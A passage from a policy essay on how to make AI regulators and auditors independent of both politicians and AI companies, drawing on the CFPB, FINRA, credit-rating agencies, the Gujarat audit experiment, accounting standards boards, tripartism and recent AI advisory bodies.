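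The rules on appointment were even weaker. Federal law limits how long an acting official can serve without Senate approval, but a new nomination extends the limit. When Trump nominated someone else in November 2025, a spokesperson told reporters that this was a "technical nomination" and that Vought was "not going anywhere" (Roll Call, *Trump nominates CFPB leader, but Vought’s ‘not going anywhere’*, 2025). Vought stayed until August 2026, when his deputy took over as acting director (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Paoletta becomes CFPB acting director*, 2026). The Senate had still not approved a permanent director.

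The lesson for an AI agency is to consider how each protection would work if the others failed. A single director is efficient if the law protects him, but without that protection a president can take control with one loyal appointee. A commission would have acted more slowly against lenders, but it would also have taken longer to dismantle. Funding is also safer if the law releases it automatically than if the director has to request it.

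The bureau's history gives little reason to think that protecting an agency from elected leaders makes people more likely to accept it. Opponents used those protections as an argument against the bureau, but some of them would have attacked any regulator that cost lenders money, so it is hard to know how much of the hostility was about the design.

### How much insulation to give

In *Insulating Agencies* (2010), the legal scholar Rachel Barkow examined how to protect an agency from industry influence. She thought lawyers paid too much attention to removal protection, since a well-organised industry has many other ways to influence a regulator. She also considered where the agency gets its money, whether its officials can later work for the companies they regulate, how it relates to other agencies and state enforcers, and whether it can collect and publish information that helps the public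 put pressure on politicians. Congress can still decide most of these matters after *Slaughter*, so her list is more useful to people designing American institutions now than it was in 2010.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, was more worried about unelected officials having too much power. In *Unelected Power* (2018), he argued that a legislature should give an agency a high degree of independence only under certain conditions. The legislature must be able to state a clear goal that has broad and steady public support, and to supervise the agency properly. There must be a known temptation for elected leaders to abandon the goal for short-term gain, as when they cut interest rates before an election. The agency's tools must be likely to work, and there must be outside experts who can judge its performance. The agency must not have to make major choices about values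 or about which groups gain and lose.

Barkow's and Tucker's advice would conflict for an AI agency. The more people worry about the power of AI companies, the more they will want the agency to have guaranteed funding and officials whom no politician can threaten. But each of these protections removes a way for voters to correct the agency, which will strengthen the suspicion that the safety movement or a group of experts wants to govern without them. The CFPB probably had too much independence by Tucker's conditions, because the parties never agreed on how far the government should protect borrowers from bad deals.

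A broad AI licensing agency would also fail several of his conditions, even though elected leaders would be tempted to approve a national champion's dangerous model before an election. People disagree about how much risk to accept, and decisions about open models would create winners and losers. An AI regulator has no number for "safe enough" comparable to a central bank's 2 per cent inflation target. Many of the outside experts have also worked for AI companies or safety groups.

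Narrower technical jobs come much closer to meeting the conditions. Whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen is a difficult but factual question, and other scientists can check the answer. So it makes sense to protect the people who test models more strongly than the people who decide what to do about the results. A minister or president could keep the power to block a model, subject to published criteria and appeal to a court. This division gives up some protection against political favouritism, but it offers a clearer answer to the complaint that nobody elected the regulator.

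### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have very little formal independence. The British institute began inside the science ministry and is an ordinary part of government, and no founding statute stops ministers from reorganising it. The US Commerce Department created the American centre, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, within its standards agency during the Biden administration. Neither country's legislature gave the head of its institute a protected term.

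Both institutes changed their names in 2025. In February the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the British institute's name and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech. The institute's chair said security had been its focus from the start, so the change may have affected its public image more than its daily work.

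The American change in June was more openly political. In the government's announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, which amounts to accusing them of a power grab. He made the centre the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and asked it to oppose foreign rules he considered burdensome to American companies. A body that both tests companies and defends their interests abroad has an obvious conflict of interest, even if its scientists are careful.

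Neither government needed a legislative vote to make these changes, so a future government could presumably change the institutes' purpose again as easily. But both institutes survived a change of governing party, perhaps because leaders who could redirect them had little reason to abolish them. They also lacked the CFPB's power to punish companies, so their survival doesn't prove that dependence on elected leaders is the better design.

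Britain could give such testers more protection by copying the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official economic forecasts while the finance minister decides on taxes and spending. The minister needs a parliamentary committee's consent to appoint or dismiss the head of the office. Parliament could give the head of the AI Security Institute the same protection, along with a multi-year budget, and leave decisions about blocking models to ministers. A minister who wanted to punish a developer for its criticism would then have to overrule the testers and defend the decision in court, because he could no longer quietly obtain a convenient test result.

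## Independence from AI companies

A government tester whom no minister can dismiss may still depend on an AI company that paid for the test or is the tester's most likely next employer. Most American proposals in 2026 tried to address this by copying the regulator of stockbrokers, even though stockbrokers fund it.

### How FINRA works

Almost every American firm that trades securities for the public must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors daily trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licenses individual professionals and settles disputes.

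Brokers pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), but three safeguards limit their control over it. Governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA and can reject its rules or overturn its punishments. The fees are compulsory, so a broker who resents a fine can't stop funding FINRA without leaving the business.

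FINRA's critics think it is still too lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also has the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted". It labelled none in the first year, though SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 whose public records seemed to justify it. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, so it isn't neutral, but anyone can check the records it used.

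A board's public majority can also become less independent over time, which the Council on Foreign Relations paper calls "composition drift". Suppose a board has twelve public governors and ten from the brokerage industry. If four of the public governors later become directors of companies that sell software to brokers, the official count is still twelve to ten, but only eight of the 22 governors have no business reason to please brokers.

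The SEC's supervision of FINRA is partly a legal necessity. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body can use on its own. A private American body with legal power to keep AI models off the market would probably need a similar supervisor, which would answer to the president after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

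### From the Hassabis framework to the Standards Authority

Hassabis proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026). He expected most of the money to come from industry, because the body would need excellent staff and a lot of computing power. It would set the benchmark scores above which a model counts as frontier and exempt models below them. The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own secret tests, so that companies could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown.

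Hassabis wanted independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI on the board, but he didn't say how many seats they would have or who would appoint them. These details would largely determine whether the labs controlled the body.

The idea was popular at first. Kahn reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful, and that even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio asked for a clear plan to make the scheme compulsory, and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

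Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. In that version, the SEC would supervise the new body. By September, Gadinis was describing a Treasury plan in which the body would report to a Treasury official, giving a single appointee even more power.

The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body, but the order stalled. Stan attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Zuckerberg also reportedly advised Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). He had a commercial reason to object, since three of Meta's competitors were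 likely to shape the rules, but he had also questioned new AI regulation more generally. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

The three companies had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed. On 13 September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. OpenAI confirmed the talks two days later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

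On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by the end of the year or in early 2027. The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, turn the labs' voluntary promises into specific practices, and decide who was qualified to audit them. The companies had not decided whether it should test models itself.

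The candidates show how hard it would be to find independent experts. 李 lists Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano as possible scientific advisers. Barnes runs METR, an evaluator that might want the authority's approval as an auditor. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises the government's testing centre. Both know the subject very well, but each would have an obvious conflict of interest. The companies had not yet approached everyone on their list, so it is possible that neither will be appointed.

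A cartel is an agreement between competitors to limit output or raise prices. Shared rules for reporting accidents do neither, though an agreement to slow down might. Gomez's complaint about participation is harder to answer. The companies do not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most developers of open models, which spares them some expense. But their models could later fall under standards that others have already written.

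The plan copies FINRA's industry funding but not its government supervision. Without a government supervisor, the authority also could not legally force anyone to obey it, so it could exclude rivals only if governments, insurers or large customers began to demand its certificate. By late September the companies had not explained how the authority would enforce its standards or who could join, and they do not appear to have launched it by early December.

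### When the tested company pays

A comparison with credit-rating agencies, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, helps explain how fees can bias a tester without a bribe. A company that sells bonds pays for its own rating and can go to another agency if one is too strict. Every agency knows that severe ratings may lose it customers.

Credit ratings provide unusually good evidence that it matters who pays an evaluator. Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's went on charging investors until 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings while it alone charged borrowers, and the difference disappeared once Standard & Poor's began charging them too.

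Fees are also a more efficient way to influence an evaluator than the hidden favours in Laffont and Tirole's model, which lose most of their value before they reach an official. A developer that renews a friendly evaluator's contract is paying legally for a service it needs anyway, so much more of the money reaches the evaluator.

The Council on Foreign Relations authors want to split the work into three parts, with separate organisations and separate money:

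| Function | What it involves | Who would pay or do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | Only funders outside the industry would pay |
| Infrastructure | Building shared testing tools, so that results are comparable | AI companies could pay, perhaps through an engineering body such as MLCommons |
| Evaluation | Testing the models | Public-interest institutions would do it, such as the research organisation RAND together with a civil-rights group |

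Companies could contribute money and engineers to shared testing infrastructure, where their influence would do the least harm. A lab that paid for a secure computer system used in every test would find it difficult to use that payment to help its own model pass.

The paper does not name a neutral source of money large enough to cover the rest. A government could pay, but a president or legislature could then threaten to cut the budget. Charitable donors could also pay, but two of the largest donors to AI safety, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, have invested in Anthropic. A compulsory levy on AI companies is probably the best option. The money would still come from the companies, but if the law fixed the rate and the recipient, none of them could withhold its share after an unfavorable result.

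Funding also won't help an evaluator that can't access the models. Companies now grant access one release at a time, under confidentiality agreements. One proposal would therefore guarantee several years of both funding and access in a single agreement, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. The agreement would also cover models that companies use only internally. The proposal also warns that a body with early access to every lab's models would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, so it would need good security.

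### The Gujarat experiment

The best direct test of how to make auditors honest comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, India. The state required many industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, but let each plant choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year trial of a different system, run with the state's pollution regulator.

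They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other group, the experimenters changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so that the plant no longer controlled the money.
- They sent independent technicians to repeat some of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
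- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates (tiny pieces of soot and dust), while the independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard.

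Emissions from plants in the reformed group also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much the plants differed from each other), with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more honestly under the new system, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

Because the changes came as a package, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. But it isn't hard to see why they would work together. An auditor gains from lying if

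value of keeping the client happy > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose an AI evaluator could keep a contract worth $5 million in profit by ignoring a dangerous flaw. If nobody repeats the test, the evaluator risks little by lying. Now suppose a second team repeats one test in five and would certainly catch the lie, and the evaluator would then lose an accreditation worth $30 million. The expected penalty is $6 million, which is more than the profit from lying. If a public body also chooses the evaluator, the developer can't promise the contract, and the profit from lying falls towards zero.

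AI regulators could copy this arrangement fairly directly. A public office could keep a list of qualified evaluators, assign them to models, pay them from a levy and have another team repeat a sample of the tests. Companies could no longer choose a friendly evaluator, and a cynical company would mind that much more than a sincere one. Campaigning for this arrangement would therefore be better evidence of a company's good faith than merely supporting audits.

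Other parts of the experiment would be harder to copy. A technician can put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but AI evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model is deceptive. Two honest teams might also get different results because one was better at drawing out the model's abilities, or because the model changed between tests. A different result on a repeated test would therefore be weak evidence that the first evaluator lied.

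Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model well. With three evaluators, random assignment would send the same one back to a developer about every third time, and the evaluator's staff might still hope to work for that developer. Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant severely, even by closing it, so honest audits gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up. A voluntary AI authority would lack that power, so even a perfect copy of the auditing system might change very little.

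### From accountants' club to standards board

Unlike Gujarat's auditors, AI auditors mostly don't have a defined limit to measure against, and Gadinis thinks they need one. He argues that companies already publish safety frameworks and test their models, but no outsider checks them against a common written standard. He would develop that standard the way international accounting rules were developed.

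In 1973 the accounting profession's own organisations set up a committee in London to write international standards. Gadinis calls it a club, and it remained one for about 25 years. The SEC then refused to recognise its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 reformers separated the standard-setting board from the industry that paid for it. The board's members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew their salaries from a foundation they did not control.

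In 2009 a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained some influence over appointments. Gadinis describes this as a veto over who sits on the standards board, but the power is a little less direct. The monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who then choose the people who write the standards. The monitoring board cannot write or reject a standard itself.

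For AI, this design would address two versions of the power-grab charge. AI companies could fund the standards board without employing its members, and a president could not dismiss those members for writing a standard he disliked. Even if the Standards Authority started badly, it could conceivably become more independent over time, as the accountants' club did.

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, also favour private standards for AI, developed through an open process with many kinds of participants. They call this a "second-best" approach for a world where the ideal one isn't practical. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) focuses more on the risk that a fast-changing technology could lead to many inconsistent and outdated standards. It proposes a permanent board to keep revising them, which fits Gadinis's plan quite well.

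The main weakness in Gadinis's argument is that the accountants reformed under pressure from the SEC, which could withhold something they wanted. An AI standards club would need similar pressure from a public authority, and in the United States that authority now answers to the president. Governments must also decide whether to make the finished standards mandatory. The White House would have less direct control over the club than over an agency, but it could still refuse to recognise a standard until the board changed it.

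Accounting boards have had to deal with this kind of pressure. During the financial crisis in October 2008, European governments wanted banks to have more freedom in how they valued their assets. The international board relaxed its rules within days, without its usual consultation. The monitoring board came after this episode, but politicians have gone on pressing standard-setters:

- A committee of the House of Representatives passed a bill to withhold money from the American accounting board unless it dropped a rule on disclosing taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Holds the Power to Tax, Not to Decide Accounting Rules*.
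- The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, told the international foundation to concentrate on ordinary financial reporting, and accused its newer sustainability board of pursuing "political and social agendas", as Treasury Today reports.
- House Republicans tried to abolish the body that inspects auditors and give its work to the SEC. ProMarket published a warning that this would weaken American oversight in China.

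If politicians will fight over something as dull as tax disclosures, they will certainly fight over a standard that could delay a highly valuable product. But attacking a private board tends to be slower and more public than phoning an official who can be fired, and the board can keep publishing its standard for other countries to adopt. Gadinis's design therefore protects better against an impatient president than against a determined one backed by Congress.

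### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark propose that a government should decide what results it wants, such as a maximum acceptable level of some harm, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and could cancel their licences.

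The market of private regulators that Hadfield and Clark propose would attract technical talent that governments struggle to hire, and no single private body would control it. But it would let companies choose their regulator, as borrowers choose a rating agency. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to stop regulators from competing by being lenient.

Judging regulators by their results is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose a careful regulator allows a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and a careless one allows a 1 per cent chance. The careless regulator still has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, so the government would learn almost nothing from its clean record. The government would have to test regulators on something more frequent, perhaps by planting known flaws in models and seeing which regulators found them.

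Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* suggests a compromise. Accredited private testers would compete, but Congress or federal rulemakers would set the standards, and the testers would report to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would judge the scientific evidence, and others would decide how to act on it. However, the centre's leaders answer to the commerce secretary, so a political appointee might still influence the evidence.

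California has begun to build part of such a market. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 requires a state agency to decide, by the start of 2028, how to designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 requires a public register of AI auditors by the start of 2029. After that, only registered auditors may audit the controls that companies need to comply with state law. Gadinis's claim that California had already "registered the inspectors" was premature, since the register is not due until 2029.

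The first law lets a company pay the organisation that assesses it a reasonable market rate, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). This prevents a company from paying more for a favourable report, but the company can still hire a different organisation the next year if it dislikes the report. Gujarat's old system had the same fault. The agency must also consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest, and must create a way to suspend or remove one that doesn't.

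The law does not require any AI company to have an audit. If someone sues a company for harm, a court may take an audit into account, but the audit does not settle the case. Companies will therefore buy audits mainly for their own reasons, such as reassuring customers, which gives auditors another incentive to be agreeable.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both measures, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, thought they would add to a confusing mix of state and national rules. Neither law forces start-ups to pay for an audit, so neither gives the biggest labs much protection from competition. As written, the laws are more likely to produce weak oversight than to shut new companies out of the market.

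### Moving between regulator and company

AB 1405 also limits when auditors can work for the companies they inspect. An early version barred them from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final rule is weaker, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must avoid relationships that would reasonably be expected to affect their judgment, but they are barred from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apparently start negotiating for one just after giving the company a favourable report.

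There is good reason to worry that evaluators will favor companies they may later work for. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) found that credit analysts who left to work for companies they had rated gave those companies more generous ratings before the move than other agencies did. But the hope of a better job can also make officials work harder. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had on average been tougher in court, probably because this demonstrated their skill.

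The two cases differ because a law firm wants to hire someone who wins cases, while a company that sells bonds may want someone who has been lenient with it. An AI tester could face either incentive, since finding a subtle flaw would impress a lab's safety team but annoy the managers who had to delay a launch. It seems sensible to be strictest about testers taking jobs with companies whose models they have just assessed, and more relaxed about other jobs in the field.

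Even a narrow ban has a cost. Suppose a tester earns $200,000 and could earn $800,000 at a lab. A year's ban on joining the lab costs her $600,000 if she stays in her public job, and $800,000 if she leaves it and cannot find other work. Many good people would not apply on those terms. The institution could pay part of her salary during the ban, and could offer a career good enough that she wants to stay. A Council on Foreign Relations paper suggests scholarships in return for public service, and clear conflict rules, so that testing becomes a profession rather than a step towards a job at a lab.

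Rules about past jobs need even more care. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Collin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. A former employee may well favour his old company, especially if he still owns its shares. But a ban on anyone who has worked at a frontier lab would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models, and a government that disliked Anthropic could punish it by applying the ban only to its former staff. A written rule could instead require every tester to sell any shares in AI companies and stay away from a former employer's models for two years. This would address most of the conflict of interest and give officials less room to single out particular companies.

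## Who sits on the body

A tester who has sold her AI shares still has opinions and friends, and no conflict-of-interest rule can remove those. Because everyone on a governing body has interests, mixed membership divides the seats among groups that want different things, so that none of them controls the result.

Mixed membership should make the body harder for a company to capture, because the company would have to win over several people, including some who distrust it. It can also add knowledge the body would otherwise lack. An AI company's engineers know how their model behaves in tests, but a hospital manager may know more about what happens when it fails on a busy ward. And people who stand to lose from a decision can argue against it beforehand, so they have less reason to think that somebody fixed the result.

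### A third party in the room

The best-known argument for giving outsiders real power over regulation is in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which builds on their 1991 article *Tripartism*. They begin with a pollution example from the political scientist John Scholz, in which a company and its regulator can each cooperate or not. The table gives the sulphur removed each year and what it costs the company.

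| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company tries to cut pollution | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading whether or not the regulator is strict, and the regulator gets another 25 tons by being strict whether or not the company evades. So they tend to end up at 75 tons and $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million. If they deal with each other repeatedly, each can punish the other's bad behaviour next time, so cooperation may last.

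Long relationships also help companies capture their regulators. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that they were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back, and recruited many inspectors from that industry. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that these conditions also favor corruption. Frontier AI meets nearly all of them. The usual remedies are to rotate inspectors and restrict their discretion, but these also make cooperation harder.

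Their solution, which they call tripartism, is to add a public-interest group as a third party. The group would see everything the regulator sees, take part in its negotiations with the company, and have the same right to sue or prosecute. In a factory, for example, an elected union representative would accompany the safety inspector, receive the report, and be able to take the case to court if the inspector would not. The inspector could then stay on good terms with the company without anyone having to trust him completely.

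Ayres and Braithwaite would let a regulator care about a company's costs. A regulator who cares a little will not make excessive demands of a company that is already cooperating, and they count this as a beneficial form of capture. In the harmful forms, the regulator ignores evasion.

Companies can capture public-interest groups too. Appointing a second group to watch the first doesn't solve this, because the second would need a watcher as well, and so on without end. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer what they call "contestable guardianship", an idea they take from economics. A shop with no competitors may still keep its prices low if it fears a new shop could open across the road. Similarly, a group that did favours for a company would risk losing its place to a rival group, and its representative would risk losing the next internal election. For this to work, members of all the groups must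 be able to find out what deals the representative has made.

They would normally give the place to one group at a time, because they feared that several groups would cause delay and talk past each other. But they were writing about enforcing existing rules, and thought one group too narrow to write new ones. The group need not be a charity. They suggest that car rental firms might be good guardians of a law on car quality. By the same reasoning, start-ups that build on open models might notice sooner than an AI safety group that a licensing rule favoured incumbents.

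Ayres and Braithwaite call their case purely theoretical. Their book, *Responsive Regulation*, warns that tripartism fails if the weaker party lacks money or expertise, and recommends public funding for technical advisers. The Tobin Project's volume on preventing capture includes a similar remedy, consumer empowerment programmes tied to regulators. A critical review, *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite do not take the subtle influence of interest groups seriously enough.

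Secrecy is a particular problem for AI. A representative who saw the results of a test of whether a model could help someone make a bioweapon could not share them with the members of her group, so they would struggle to tell whether she had done her job. Few groups can interpret such tests, and several of those depend on the same donors. Rivals would therefore find it hard to contest her seat.

### Seats, votes and vetoes

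Tripartism gives the outside group a seat and a right to sue, but no vote on the regulator's decisions. On a board, a member with only a seat can hear the evidence and argue, a member with a vote can help decide, and a member with a veto can block a decision alone. Founders who say the public will be "represented" may mean a seat, a vote or a veto.

Suppose a board has nine seats, split equally among AI companies, public-interest groups and independent scientists. A company may release its model unless the board votes to stop it. If n members can vote and a decision needs q votes, n − q + 1 members can block it by voting no.

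| Who votes | Votes needed to stop a release | Votes that prevent this | Extra votes the company members need |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| All nine | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| All nine | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| All nine, each with a veto | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Six, because the public-interest members have no vote | 4 | 3 | 0 |

If a simple majority can stop a dangerous model, the companies must persuade two other members to block the decision. If stopping it takes seven votes, the companies can block it alone, so the mixed membership has not made capture any harder. In the last row, the public-interest members can speak but not vote, so the companies can prevent any decision, even though the board still needs only a simple majority and companies still hold only three of the nine seats.

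The result also depends on what happens if the board does nothing. If every model instead needed seven votes before its release, the three public-interest members could block every release, and critics who fear a power grab by the AI safety movement would have a good case. Readers can learn very little about who has power from a charter that lists the seats but omits the voting rule and the default.

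### Laymen on a science committee

The US National Institutes of Health set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee on 7 October 1974, according to NIH's *About Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)*. Biologists had learned to combine genes from different organisms, and people worried about what might escape from a laboratory. Critics complained that scientists were regulating their own research. In the late 1970s the health secretary, Joseph Califano, ordered the committee to add several non-scientists, and one of them, the former congressman Ray Thornton, became its chairman. The National Library of Medicine records that several scientists protested, fearing that laymen would not understand the science. They included Paul Berg, who had organised the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of this research.

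The committee survived the arrival of its new members, and their presence did not halt the research. *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* recounts that by 1982 laboratory work had proved generally safe and the early fears had faded. In 1983 the committee began to review gene transfer into humans. The new members don't deserve much credit for easing those fears, since safe research would probably have reassured people anyway.

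A city board is a better test of Berg's fear. *A Controversy On Tape* describes how Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held public hearings on the research in the summer of 1976. Berg and James Watson, another Nobel laureate, wrote to the mayor, fearing he would ban it. The city council instead suspended the experiments for six months and appointed nine citizens to assess the local risks. They questioned experts on both sides for five months, then recommended letting the work continue with extra safeguards. The citizens could evidently handle a technical subject, though they had plenty of time and one fairly narrow question. A board given two weeks to decide on a new AI model would have less time and a broader question.

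### Thirteen chief executives

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security announced an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise it on protecting power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. The department's secretary chose all 22 members, who are listed in SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024). Thirteen ran large companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The other nine were three public officials, three leaders of civil rights or civil liberties groups, and three researchers or heads of research organisations.

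The AI researcher Timnit Gebru wrote that "Foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement", as quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Critics question tech-heavy lineup of new Homeland Security AI safety board* (2024). ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation* covered a different complaint, that nobody on the board represented open-source developers. The founding notice from the Department of Homeland Security (2024) limited the board to providing information and advice, but its members had regular access to a cabinet secretary and could influence which dangers he took seriously. Three of the thirteen company executives on the board ran an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor, so they represented users of AI more than its makers. This mix was reasonable for a board on infrastructure, but it would be hard to defend on a body that regulated the developers.

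The board had thirteen powerful executives as members but lasted less than a year. On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office, the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, according to a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025). The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board itself from 7 March, along with seven other bodies, under an order to shrink the bureaucracy.

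### A thousand participants in Brussels

The EU tried to involve a wide range of people in writing the code of practice that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with its AI Act. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) reports that nearly 1,000 stakeholders from industry, civil society and academia took part from September 2024, in four working groups led by experts. The appointed experts, thirteen according to Euronews (2025), did the drafting.

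Participants had unequal access. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with another campaign group, LobbyControl, found that the companies developing the models had their own workshops with the experts. Other participants mostly attended crowded online meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance and vote for the ones they wanted answered. They could not speak, and could react to speakers only with emojis. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when, according to one participant, the organisers said only minor changes were still possible. Nemitz and Oueslati complained that a few leading American companies later received private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest text.

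The campaigners also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. One firm had recently won an award as a Microsoft partner, and a think tank in the same consortium had Apple, Google and Meta among its paying members. The campaigners took this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. A professor of public management they consulted said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest, though they could be a political problem.

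Google complained that the process was unfair in the other direction because other groups heavily outnumbered the model developers. They did, but a participant who can only send an emoji has less influence than one who can argue with the draft's author.

Some changes in the third draft did favour the companies. It made large-scale illegal discrimination an optional risk for developers to consider, as Google and Microsoft had asked in identical words, and weakened several copyright duties to "reasonable efforts". These changes suggest that the companies had influence, but the drafters may have agreed with them that the earlier text went beyond the law. Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had weakened the code. The consumer organisation BEUC's *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) welcomed the chairs' openness and thanked them for the civil society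 workshop. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that others praised the inclusiveness of the process but found the drafting too fast and too technical to follow.

The final code appeared on 10 July 2025. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that it is voluntary and creates no new legal duties. Its voluntary status probably mattered more than the workshops. A code that no big developer signed would have been useless, as one campaigner told the investigators, so the drafters had to offer the companies enough to get their signatures. This gave the companies, and no other participants, something close to a collective veto. To fix this, the EU would have had to make the rules binding or be ready to impose its own if the companies refused to sign.

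### Forty members at the UN

The UN's scientific panel on AI has an open call, disclosure rules and a limit of two members per country, so it avoids most of the faults that critics found in Washington and Brussels. Its 40 members serve as individuals, and the secretary-general recommended them to the General Assembly.

The United States voted against the panel anyway. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had told the Security Council that his country rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. That objection was to having a global body at all, so changing every name on the list would not have met it. Careful selection may still have helped win over some of the 117 states that voted in favour, though many would probably have supported any reasonable list.

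### Who brings the evidence

Public consultations are one way to check whether outsiders bring knowledge that companies don't. American agencies usually have to invite written comments before they make a rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments submitted to 40 federal consultations about AI and counted the sources the comments cited.

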